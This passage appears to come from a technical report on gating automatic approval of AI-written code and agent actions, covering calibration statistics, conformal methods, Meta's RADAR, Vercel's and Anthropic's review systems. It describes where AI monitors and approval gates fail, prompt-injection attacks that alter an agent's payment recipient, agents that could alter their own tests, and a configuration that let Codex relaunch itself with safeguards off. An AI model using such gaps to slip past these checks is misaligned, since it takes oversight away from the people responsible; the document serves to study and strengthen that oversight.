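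For models trained on human feedback, the confidence a model states can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), but this depends on how the question is worded. When confidence was measured by agreement across samples, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found a calibration error of 17.6 percentage points on the kinds of question used in training and 30.5 on other kinds. Extra training lowered these errors to 9.7 and 18.2.

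Models designed to return probabilities do better. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. They had a commercial model, Jev, sort short user requests by what the user wanted, and its calibration error was about 2 percentage points. Even so, 4 of the 728 Portuguese answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00 were wrong. (Jev rounds to two decimals.)

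### Why ranking decides how much a gate can approve

A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for gating because no threshold separates its mistakes from its correct answers. Gating requires a score that ranks bad proposals below good ones. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. In the audit by Brom and Weigang, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

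Lowering a gate's threshold increases coverage and usually raises the approved-error rate. A risk-coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage. Brom and Weigang trace the explicit study of this trade-off, known as selective classification, to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). The table below gives such a curve for an invented set of 3,000 labelled code changes, of which 90 are bad.

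| Lowest confidence approved | Changes approved | Coverage | Bad changes approved | Observed approved-error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 600 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 1,100 | 37% | 3 | 0.27% |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 50% | 7 | 0.47% |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 67% | 14 | 0.70% |
| 0.80 | 2,400 | 80% | 24 | 1.00% |
| Any | 3,000 | 100% | 90 | 3.00% |

A perfect score would put all 90 bad changes at the bottom of the ranking, and escalating about 2% of the changes would then bring the approved-error rate down to 1%. No method can escalate less than that. If $\mu$ is the share of all proposals that are bad and $\alpha$ is the limit, Kotte shows that the gate must hold back at least

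$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With a useless score, about 3% of the approved changes would be bad at every threshold, so the gate could not approve any. The same test protects the company in both cases, but the useless score reduces coverage from 98% to zero.

The minimum share of outputs that a gate must hold back can be high when the model is weak. In Kotte's study, the average error rate for extracting names was 46%, so a gate with a 10% limit on errors among accepted outputs must hold back at least 40% of all outputs. At limits of 20% or less, the most powerful of three statistical tests yielded an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit.

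Two models with similar accuracy can differ widely in coverage. On the Portuguese requests, Jev was right 94.7% of the time with an AUROC of 0.905, and a fine-tuned version of an open model called Laya was right 95.5% of the time with an AUROC of 0.958. When Brom and Weigang required 99% accuracy among the answers accepted without review, tested thresholds let Jev decide 338 requests in every 1,000 on average and Laya 817. Rounding explains part of the gap, because about three quarters of Jev's answers share the score 1.00 and the gate has to accept or refuse them together.

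### Testing from the strictest threshold down

In the invented example, it would be tempting to choose 0.80, the loosest threshold with an observed rate of no more than 1%. But 24 bad changes in 2,400 is only an estimate, and the true rate could easily be higher. The statistical procedure allows for that:

1. Draw a random sample of proposals like those the gate will receive, and have people label each one good or bad. This is the calibration set.
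2. Fix the limit, the level of certainty and the list of thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. Start with the strictest threshold that approves enough proposals to test. Count the approved proposals, $n$, and the bad ones among them, $k$.
4. Find the upper bound $u$, which is the approved-error rate at which $k$ or fewer bad proposals would turn up only 5% of the time.
5. If $u$ is within the limit, move to the next looser threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

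The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which describes how many bad proposals a random sample contains:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^{i}(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

If none of the $n$ approved proposals in the sample is bad, the upper bound $u$ on the error rate is given by $(1-u)^n = 0.05$. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of approved proposals are bad, a company needs a sample of 299 approved proposals with no bad ones, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

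In the example, the upper bound is 0.50% at a threshold of 0.99, 0.70% at 0.97, 0.87% at 0.95 and 1.09% at 0.90. The test therefore stops at 0.90, and the gate uses 0.95, which gives 50% coverage. At 0.80 the bound would have been 1.40%.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the risk that a bad one passes by luck. If a company tried 20 thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, there would be 20 opportunities for that to happen. With a fixed order, the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. The alternative is to make every test stricter by dividing the 5% among the 20 thresholds, which would raise the number of clean approvals needed from 299 to 597.

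Labels are the main expense. The 299 proposals must be ones the gate would approve, so if the strictest threshold approves 20% of proposals, the company has to label about 1,500. At $30 a review, that costs $45,000. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 approvals with no errors. A good gate can still fail the smaller test, because with a true approved-error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of making 299 approvals without a bad one.

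There is strong evidence that the extra caution is worthwhile. Brom and Weigang drew thousands of calibration sets from the same data and checked how often each rule gave a threshold that missed its accuracy target. Where the target was hard to meet, picking by the observed rate missed it in 39% to 53% of draws. A miss rate of about half is expected, because the rule stops where the estimate just reaches the target, and the true accuracy is as likely to be below the estimate as above it. In 147 of 190 evaluations, picking by the observed rate failed clearly more often than the permitted 5%, while the fixed-order test did so in none.

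### Two kinds of guarantee

The fixed-order test is one case of a general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each possible setting of a system, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and accepts only the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. A setting can combine several thresholds, and the error rate need not rise or fall steadily as they change. Any testing order is valid if the company chooses it without looking at the calibration data, though a poor order may stop the test early.

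*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead guarantees that, on average, the chance that the next proposal is both bad and approved is within a set limit. For each threshold, an approval gate that uses this method counts the calibration proposals that are both bad and approved, adds one, and divides by the number of calibration proposals plus one. It then uses the loosest threshold at which the result is within the limit.

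*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over the choice of calibration set as well as the next proposal. Suppose many companies use the method with a 1% limit, and half end up with a rate of 0.5% and half with 1.5%. The guarantee holds because the average is 1%, even though half the companies are over the limit. With Learn then Test at 95% certainty, a company has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. The guarantee on the average is weaker but needs fewer labels. For a 1% limit, 99 calibration proposals are enough if none is both bad and approved.

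Conformal risk control also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the gate becomes stricter. The share of all proposals that are bad and approved meets this requirement, but the approved-error rate doesn't, because a stricter gate can remove proportionally more good proposals than bad ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces each item's loss with the worst loss it would have at that setting or any stricter one, which makes the method more cautious.

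Learn then Test seems the better choice for an approval gate, since a company uses only the one threshold it picked. But the 5% chance of a bad threshold applies to each calibration, so a company that recalibrates every month with fresh data could have up to a 46% chance of using at least one bad threshold during the year.

### AI judges that decline to answer

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the fixed-order test to AI judges, models that decide which of two texts is better. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above the threshold. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the preference of most human annotators, and the test limits how often people would disagree with the verdicts given.

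The usual confidence scores, GPT-4's token probabilities and its stated confidence, were poor. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, both had calibration errors of about 22 percentage points, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.55. Jung and colleagues replaced them with "simulated annotators". They prompted the model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities, so confidence falls when the simulations give different answers. This reduced calibration error to 9.5 points and raised AUROC to 0.72.

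Most of that gain seems to come from varying the examples and averaging, and imitating real people may explain only a small part of it. When Jung and colleagues gave the example judgments random labels, the calibration error was 11.3 points and the AUROC was 0.71.

Jung and colleagues also arranged the judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, which passes pairs to GPT-4 by the same rule. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict. Each model has its own threshold, tested on the calibration pairs that the earlier models passed on. They allowed the whole cascade a 10% chance of missing its target, split equally among the three tests.

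The next table gives results averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. Each cell shows coverage, followed by the share of splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

| Dataset and target agreement | GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | GPT-4 threshold picked by observed agreement | Tested cascade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR (summaries), 90% | 90%, 42% | 58%, 48% | 56%, 91% |
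| Chatbot Arena (chatbot answers), 85% | 95%, 0.1% | 61%, 54% | 63%, 91% |
| Auto-J (mixed judging tasks), 80% | 72%, 2% | 43%, 57% | 43%, 90% |

The tested cascade reached its target about as often as designed, with roughly the same coverage as a threshold picked by observed agreement. The cases it left without a verdict were also harder. On those Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the other pairs.

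The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the Chatbot Arena verdicts, but with five simulated annotators the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and covered 61% of pairs instead of 63%.

### A follow-up with weaker results

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer judges and more datasets. They also replaced the simulated annotators' average with a small neural network, trained to rank verdicts that people agreed with above verdicts they disagreed with. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge on AlpacaEval, this raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71.

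They set the target at 85% agreement and again allowed a 10% chance of missing it, so about 90% of runs should have succeeded. The table gives the share that did. Cascade A consists of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and cascade B of Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Dataset | Simulated annotators, A | Learned ranking, A | Simulated annotators, B | Learned ranking, B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
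| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned ranking did better in all eight comparisons but reached 90% in only two. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-order test is valid for any score, so a bad score should lower coverage but not the success rate. With token probabilities as the score, both cascades gave verdicts on more than half of the HH-RLHF pairs and reached the target in none of the 1,000 runs.

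Some shortfall is expected, since agreement on a limited test set can fall below 85% by chance even when the true rate is higher. Chance can't plausibly explain a success rate of zero. Either the calibration pairs differed from the test pairs or the procedure departed from the theory. A company should therefore check its own implementation on labelled proposals that it kept out of the calibration set.

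### Approving an agent's actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the system carries out those that score below a calibrated threshold. For the rest, another model chooses whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

On 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, the system handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for the unguarded agent, AutoGLM. The harm rate did not clearly improve, rising from 3.6% to 4.4% on one measure and falling from 6.4% to 5.3% on another. On 150 harmless tasks, the gate's over-intervention rate was only 0.4%. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones.

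Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful automatic actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. However, they describe a budget of 1% as meaning that at most 1% of the actions taken automatically are harmful, on average. If the gate let through only 20% of proposals, the formula would allow up to 5% of automatic actions to be harmful under the same budget.

A limit on the average error rate can also hide concentrated failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which text from a web page or email changes the details of an agent's action, such as the recipient of a payment. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields in the data. If all the errors fell in these fields, a 1% limit over all fields would allow about 8% of them to be wrong. In one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall limit had an error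 rate of only 2.9% but let through every destination field that the attack had changed.

The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit on destination fields, violations stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models. But the score for useful work fell to 9–15%, compared with 24–34% under a single threshold based on average loss. Passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify. The calibration sets held at most 22 such fields, and even zero errors in 22 fields can't support a limit below 4.3%.

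### What a 1% limit allows

Even with a single kind of proposal, a limit on the average error rate lets through some proposals that are riskier than the limit suggests. In the invented example, the changes with confidence between 0.95 and 0.97 include 4 bad ones in 400, or 1%. They pass the statistical test because safer changes with higher confidence bring the average down. Under the cost rule of the earlier worked example, a change needs review once its chance of being bad exceeds 0.88%, so all 400 should go to a reviewer.

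The error limit has to come from outside the test. Brom and Weigang note that which kind of error is worse depends on the action, and that the organisation must decide this with whoever is accountable for the process. It is therefore best to use costs to set the limit for each class of proposal, and a test to check whether the gate meets it. Each class then needs its own labels, so ten classes with a 1% limit each would need at least 2,990 error-free approvals in total.

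All these guarantees assume that future proposals resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues found that their cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs when it judged answers from chatbots absent from the calibration data. But when Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev in English, it gave the guaranteed 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee designed to hold continuously while a model is being updated, and reports no violations of error limits of 20% to 30% in 20 repeated runs on medical exam questions.

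The labels may also be wrong. In one example from Jung and colleagues, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. Every annotator preferred an answer that wrongly refers to Tesla as "she", and Mistral-7B chose it too, so its verdict counts as correct. The test certifies agreement with the annotators, even when they missed an error.

For approval gates, labeling errors in the calibration set could matter more than any of the statistics. If the people who label the set catch only half of the bad proposals, a certified limit of 1% is really a limit of 2%. At the 13.6% catch rate mentioned earlier, it would be 7.4%. A company should therefore review the calibration set more slowly and carefully than it reviews ordinary proposals, and correct the labels when an approved change later causes trouble.

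## Approving low-risk classes of change through layered checks

A company needs hundreds of carefully labelled proposals for each class to certify a limit on errors. Meta relies more on the outcomes of earlier changes. Its engineers pick a kind of change that rarely does harm, such as deleting unused code, and let those changes skip human review if they pass a series of different checks. When the record of those changes looks good, the engineers add another kind of change or loosen a threshold.

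An engineer who approves a whole class of change can study it properly once, which is probably worth more than a glance at each of the next thousand changes. Using several checks can also catch more bad changes than using one. If three checks each miss 30% of bad changes and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of bad changes get past all three. More good changes are escalated too. If each check also stops 10% of good changes, again independently, about 27% of good changes go to a person for review. If all three checks miss the same 30% of bad changes, the combined miss rate stays at 30%, which is a real danger when similar AI models do the checking.

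### How a change gets through RADAR

The route through RADAR depends on who or what wrote the change. Adams and colleagues describe four kinds of source.

| Source of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Usual risk threshold | AI reviewer reads each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriting program | The program | None | No |
| Rewriting program that uses a language model | The program's configuration | P20 | Yes |
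| AI agent following a runbook | The runbook's record | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Human author | The author's role and experience | P5 | Yes |

A fixed program, such as one that renames a function everywhere it appears, does the same thing each time, so engineers approve the program rather than each change it makes. Meta's AI coding agent, RACER, follows runbooks, each a standing set of instructions for one type of job. RACER adds about 3,000 changes a week to the shared codebase, 59% of them without human revisions.

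Each runbook must qualify for automatic approval separately. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and landed enough changes to judge its record. Each also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that an agent can't alter the tests without human review.

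A change from an approved runbook then goes through three layers of checks. First, fixed rules send it to a person if it touches open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law. The second layer is the risk threshold. Third, the AI reviewer checks the code for safe signals, such as dead code removal, formatting, new tests or extra logging, and for risk signals, such as bugs, security holes, slow code or large structural changes. The change can be approved only if every part fits a safe category and the reviewer has the 8-out-of-10 confidence described earlier. A single risk signal sends the change to a person, however confident the reviewer is.

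Adams and colleagues don't report how often judgments rated 8 or higher are correct. Stated confidence tends to be badly calibrated, so the cutoff of 8 is best read as a rule of thumb.

An approved change waits for a set time before it takes effect. A person can still reject it during that time, but the delay helps only if someone reviews the change.

Human authors must have an eligible role and belong to a team with an on-call rota, so someone is responsible for fixing faults. If their change passes the first of two steps, they can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter second step, it may not need the later review.

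Organisations within Meta can adjust these settings. One organisation has relaxed the threshold for AI-written changes so far that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. The published results don't separate that organisation from the rest, so they don't show how much the risk score adds.

### How much a clean record proves

Sixty days without an incident are stronger evidence that a runbook is safe when it lands more changes. A runbook that lands 10 changes a day lands 600 in that time. If it caused incidents at the rate of an ordinary Meta change, about 17 in 10,000 in data from 2023, it would still have a 36% chance of causing none. At 2,000 changes a day, it would land 120,000, and having no incidents would rule out, with 95% confidence, an incident rate above 1 in 40,000.

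Daily limits on automatic approvals matter most while a runbook has a short track record. If the runbook starts producing faulty changes and the team takes a day to notice, a limit of 10 ensures that at most 10 of them have been approved.

A record also applies only to the model and instructions that produced it. Ona, which sells AI coding agents, treats swapping the AI model as a material change to its internal engineering policy, and the change needs approval from the head of product design and engineering (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). It would make sense to restart the 60 days as well, since a runbook that uses a new model is in effect a new source.

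### Where the risk score comes from

Meta built its Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it used to block most code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model was fine-tuned on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused a production incident. The labels came from incident reviews in which experts traced the cause. The model takes a change's title, test plan and code and predicts 1 for an incident or 0 for none. The score is the probability it assigns to 1.

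That score is a poor estimate of the real probability of an incident because Abreu and colleagues trained the model on one incident for every five harmless changes, when the true proportion was about one in 500. They did this to give the model enough examples of incidents to learn from. The score can still rank changes by risk, so Meta uses percentiles.

Training on outcomes made the language model much better at ranking changes by risk. Across 181,052 later changes, the tenth that the fine-tuned model rated riskiest contained 42.3% of the incidents. The figure was 22.6% for the same model without fine-tuning, with a small classifier on top, and 27.9% for a simpler statistical model that used facts such as whether the same file had caused an earlier incident.

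A company that lacks Meta's incident history can't compensate by using a general-purpose language model to rate the risk of each change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, tested this approach using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky changes a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Newer language models did better than older ones but reached only 0.261, even with worked examples in the prompt. A model built on measures of the code's complexity reached 0.809.

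The score seems to have served its first purpose well. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta held back only 16% of changes in the winter 2023 freeze. Compared with the previous winter, it landed 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages. Other things will have changed between the two winters, but a dangerous ranking would probably have shown up in the outage figures. During a major partner event in 2024, Meta also landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on production.

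### What a percentile threshold lets in

In the test data from Abreu and colleagues, 181,052 changes caused 305 incidents. The number of incidents at each level of risk can be calculated from these data.

| Changes ranked by risk score | Share of all incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 88 |
| Next 5% | 16.1% | 54 |
| Next 40% | 46.2% | 19 |
| Safest 50% | 11.5% | 4 |

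A P50 threshold would have admitted the changes in the bottom row. That row's figure of 4 in 10,000 depends on how risky Meta's changes were in 2023 and how well the model ranked them.

At Prime Video, about 5% of changes have caused incidents. If a score ranked Prime Video's changes as accurately as Meta's score ranks Meta's changes, the safest half would cause about 115 incidents per 10,000 changes, roughly 30 times as many as at Meta under the same P50 setting. The earlier example let a change skip review if its chance of being bad was below 0.88%. The average risk in Meta's safest half is below that limit, but in Prime Video's it would be above it.

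The same thing can happen inside one company. If its coding agents start writing riskier code and the company keeps ranking new changes against each other, P50 still admits half of them, and the company can't tell from the threshold that anything has changed. To control the harm, a company has to make a table like this from its own recent changes and choose the highest percentile at which the incident rate stays below its limit.

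### RADAR's results

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. At its peak, it reviewed more than 25,000 a day. The revert rate for RADAR-reviewed changes was one third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

These impressive ratios don't measure the effect of removing human review, because RADAR picks changes that would have been safer anyway. In the 2023 data, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about one eighth of the rate of the riskier half, a gap that RADAR did not cause. Thresholds of P20 and P5 are even stricter, and dead code removal and formatting seldom break anything, whoever reviews them. A ratio of one to fifty could therefore arise even if human review of these same changes would have prevented some incidents. Measuring the effect of removing review would require comparing eligible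 changes with and without it, preferably assigned at random.

RADAR's incident and revert rates may also be too low, because both are shares of all the changes it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land. If all the incidents and reverts came from the changes it landed, those changes would have about one thirty-first the incident rate of other changes and just over half the revert rate.

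After Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign that safety had got worse. However, there was no control group, and they note that other rules and models may have changed at the same time. They don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident figures for before and after. The relevant changes are those between P25 and P50, which the old threshold would have excluded, but they count those changes' incidents together with those of all 535,290 changes.

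A footnote gives a better answer to the selection problem. Experts at Meta examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. If they were right, human review would not have prevented any of these incidents, regardless of how RADAR picked its changes. Hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot, which supports their judgment. But they were assessing their own company's system, and the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or the experts' method.

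The number of incidents was probably small. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages. At one fiftieth of that rate, the changes RADAR reviewed would have caused about 21 incidents. Even if reviewers would have missed all 21, their true catch rate for such faults could be as high as 13%. The footnote doesn't cover reverts, which are far more common.

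Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or roughly 70% less time. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction is 77%. Under either interpretation, the figure compares easy changes with harder ones.

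### Where other companies draw the line

Vercel, which hosts websites, uses only two classes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a codebase that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. A language model labels each one high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high-risk and need a human reviewer. Styling, documentation, tests, refactors and features that are still switched off are low-risk, and a low-risk label is normally enough for approval. Whatever the model's label, any change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and any change to files with designated owners needs a human reviewer.

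RADAR's AI reviewer has to find every part of a change safe, while Vercel's model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk. The model has to quote lines from the change before it chooses a label, and Vercel tuned it to label too many changes high-risk rather than too few. In two of the most sensitive categories, it still labelled 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes low-risk. Some of those changes may have been harmless, such as a corrected comment in the login code.

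Vercel introduced the system in three stages. First, the model labelled changes for about three weeks without affecting anyone's work. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels. Finally, low-risk changes began to skip review. Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its normal level.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. Vercel's conclusion that skipping review made no measurable difference is fair, but two reverts are too few to show much. If review had no effect, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The groups also weren't random, since engineers chose when to ask for a review and probably asked more often when they were unsure.

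The one rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had labelled high-risk and a human reviewer had approved. Vercel had also found that more than half of its human approvals came without comments. These findings are reasonable evidence that mandatory review had been protecting the company less than it seemed.

Ona's policy requires a change to meet six conditions, which include being under 1,000 lines and not touching databases, infrastructure or login code. Authors can't classify their own changes as low-risk, though they could still split a large change into several small ones to get under the line limit. A person must still press the merge button. In the four weeks after the policy began, the number of merged changes tripled and the median time from opening to merging fell by 74%. Stark gives no figures for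 reverts or incidents, so these results don't establish whether the policy is safe.

More than 19% of changes at the software company Intercom now go ahead without a human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*.

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has been more cautious about who qualifies. Its plan for an open-source version of RADAR limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question (PyTorch, 2026). InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system, GreenLight, now lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' changes. An open-source project receives changes from strangers, so a record of trust in the author matters more there than inside a company.

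### Spending the saved time on risky changes

Part of the argument for automatic approval is that reviewers will spend the time they save on changes that need closer review. At Vercel, the first review of a large high-risk change used to start after 24.7 hours and now starts after 9. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is a before-and-after comparison, but a rise that large is encouraging.

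*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Software picked an additional reviewer for about half of them. Authors who tried to land a change in that half without approval from the additional reviewer or another highly recommended one saw a warning and had to give a reason.

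Authors abandoned 13% more of these changes than of those in the control group. Comments rose by 6%, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The whole process took only 0.45% longer.

Because the trial was randomised, the extra attention almost certainly caused these differences. Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents, so we don't know whether it prevented any. At the 2023 rate for the riskiest 5%, each half of the trial would have produced about 70 incidents, and the number would have had to fall by around a third to be distinguishable from chance. The risk score is a model's prediction, so an author can lower it without making a change safer. Reviewers also spent just 1% more time actively reading.

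Meta is also trying to show reviewers where to look. Liu and colleagues highlighted two blocks of code in each change using the risk model's attention weights, which indicate the parts of the input it drew on most. In 54% of cases, the highlights covered the lines that had caused an outage, while marking only 26% of the changed lines.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has combined the two ideas in one system. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals after automated tests, an AI code review and a separate security review. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%, though part of that fall could come from a larger share of easy changes. The team treats reverts and incidents as a limit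 on how far it can cut human review, since the time saved on reviewing is lost if people then spend it on repairs.

### When an AI reviewer has no comments

Many companies already have an AI reviewer that comments on code, and it is tempting to approve any change on which it has no comments. OpenAI's reviewer shows why that can be a mistake. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. They wanted comments that maximise

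$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose that catching a bug saves $10,000, checking a comment costs $20, and a false alarm costs $1,000 in lost trust. The reviewer should then comment only if it estimates more than about a 9% chance that it has found a bug, so it should not comment at 5%. Under the earlier cost rule, however, the gate should block a change that has a 5% chance of losing $10,000, rather than send it to a human reviewer.

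A false alarm has different consequences in the two jobs. At an approval gate, it leads to one unnecessary review, which costs about $40 in the worked example, so the gate should raise the alarm far more readily. Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish their reviewer from the automated checks they use to train coding models. They tune those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. They also warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

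OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, so a gate that approved the rest would have let through 64%. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and most of the code such a gate would receive is AI-written.

Ona's engineers accepted 88% of the AI reviewer's comments, and the company took this as a reason to ask whether the reviewer could approve some changes outright. This reasoning confuses commenting on changes with approving them, because the 88% measures how often the reviewer is right when it comments and doesn't account for the bugs it misses. RADAR avoids this problem in principle, because its AI reviewer must positively classify each part of a change as safe.

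### What people stop learning

Reviewers learn the codebase by reading other people's changes, and Adams and colleagues worry that automatic approval will reduce this learning. They mention a network analysis suggesting that the trade-off is favourable for now, because RADAR handles different changes from those people usually review. They give no figures from the analysis, and they warn that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes.

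Engineers seem to learn little from reviewing the deletion of unused code, but they would learn more from reviewing small feature changes. Since the cost rule can count what reviewers learn, a company could set a stricter threshold for automatic approval in the classes from which its engineers learn most.

Engineers at Vercel still chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, and some teams said they valued the collaboration, though 70% of those reviews contained no comments. At Anthropic, by contrast, Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This may work while the automated checks are good, but people still review the riskiest changes, and they will find these harder to judge if they have stopped reading the rest of the code.

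## Using a second AI model to approve an agent's actions

Meta can study one class of code change and then let thousands of similar changes skip review. A coding agent's commands vary much more. Within an hour, an agent might run tests, install a package, query a cloud server and delete a branch, and deleting the branch could be fine or disastrous, depending on what the user asked for. Anthropic, OpenAI and the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, therefore think a second AI model should decide most permission requests. The first model proposes commands, and the second only judges whether each command should run.

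### Why people switch the checks off

The older safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each command. A user who asked Kiro to fix a failing test would see separate prompts before it ran the tests, edited the file and reran the tests. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that during one week Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. The approval rate for Claude Code is almost the same.

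A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests people pay less attention to the requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions in that week started with every tool trusted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written allow rules for shell commands, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to cover any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so such a rule removes most of the protection.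 Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where one configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

These habits limit how many dangerous actions even perfect reviewers could stop. Suppose dangerous actions are equally common in every session and a quarter of sessions have no checks. Users who caught every dangerous action in the other sessions would stop 75% of the total. A model that checked every session would stop 83% if it missed 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in March 2026.

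That comparison favours the model only if the people who now bypass the checks agree to use it. Anthropic leaves a user's chosen default in place, though it may ask once whether they want to switch. Some of these people may also work in isolated containers, where a bad command can't do much damage.

### One command through auto mode

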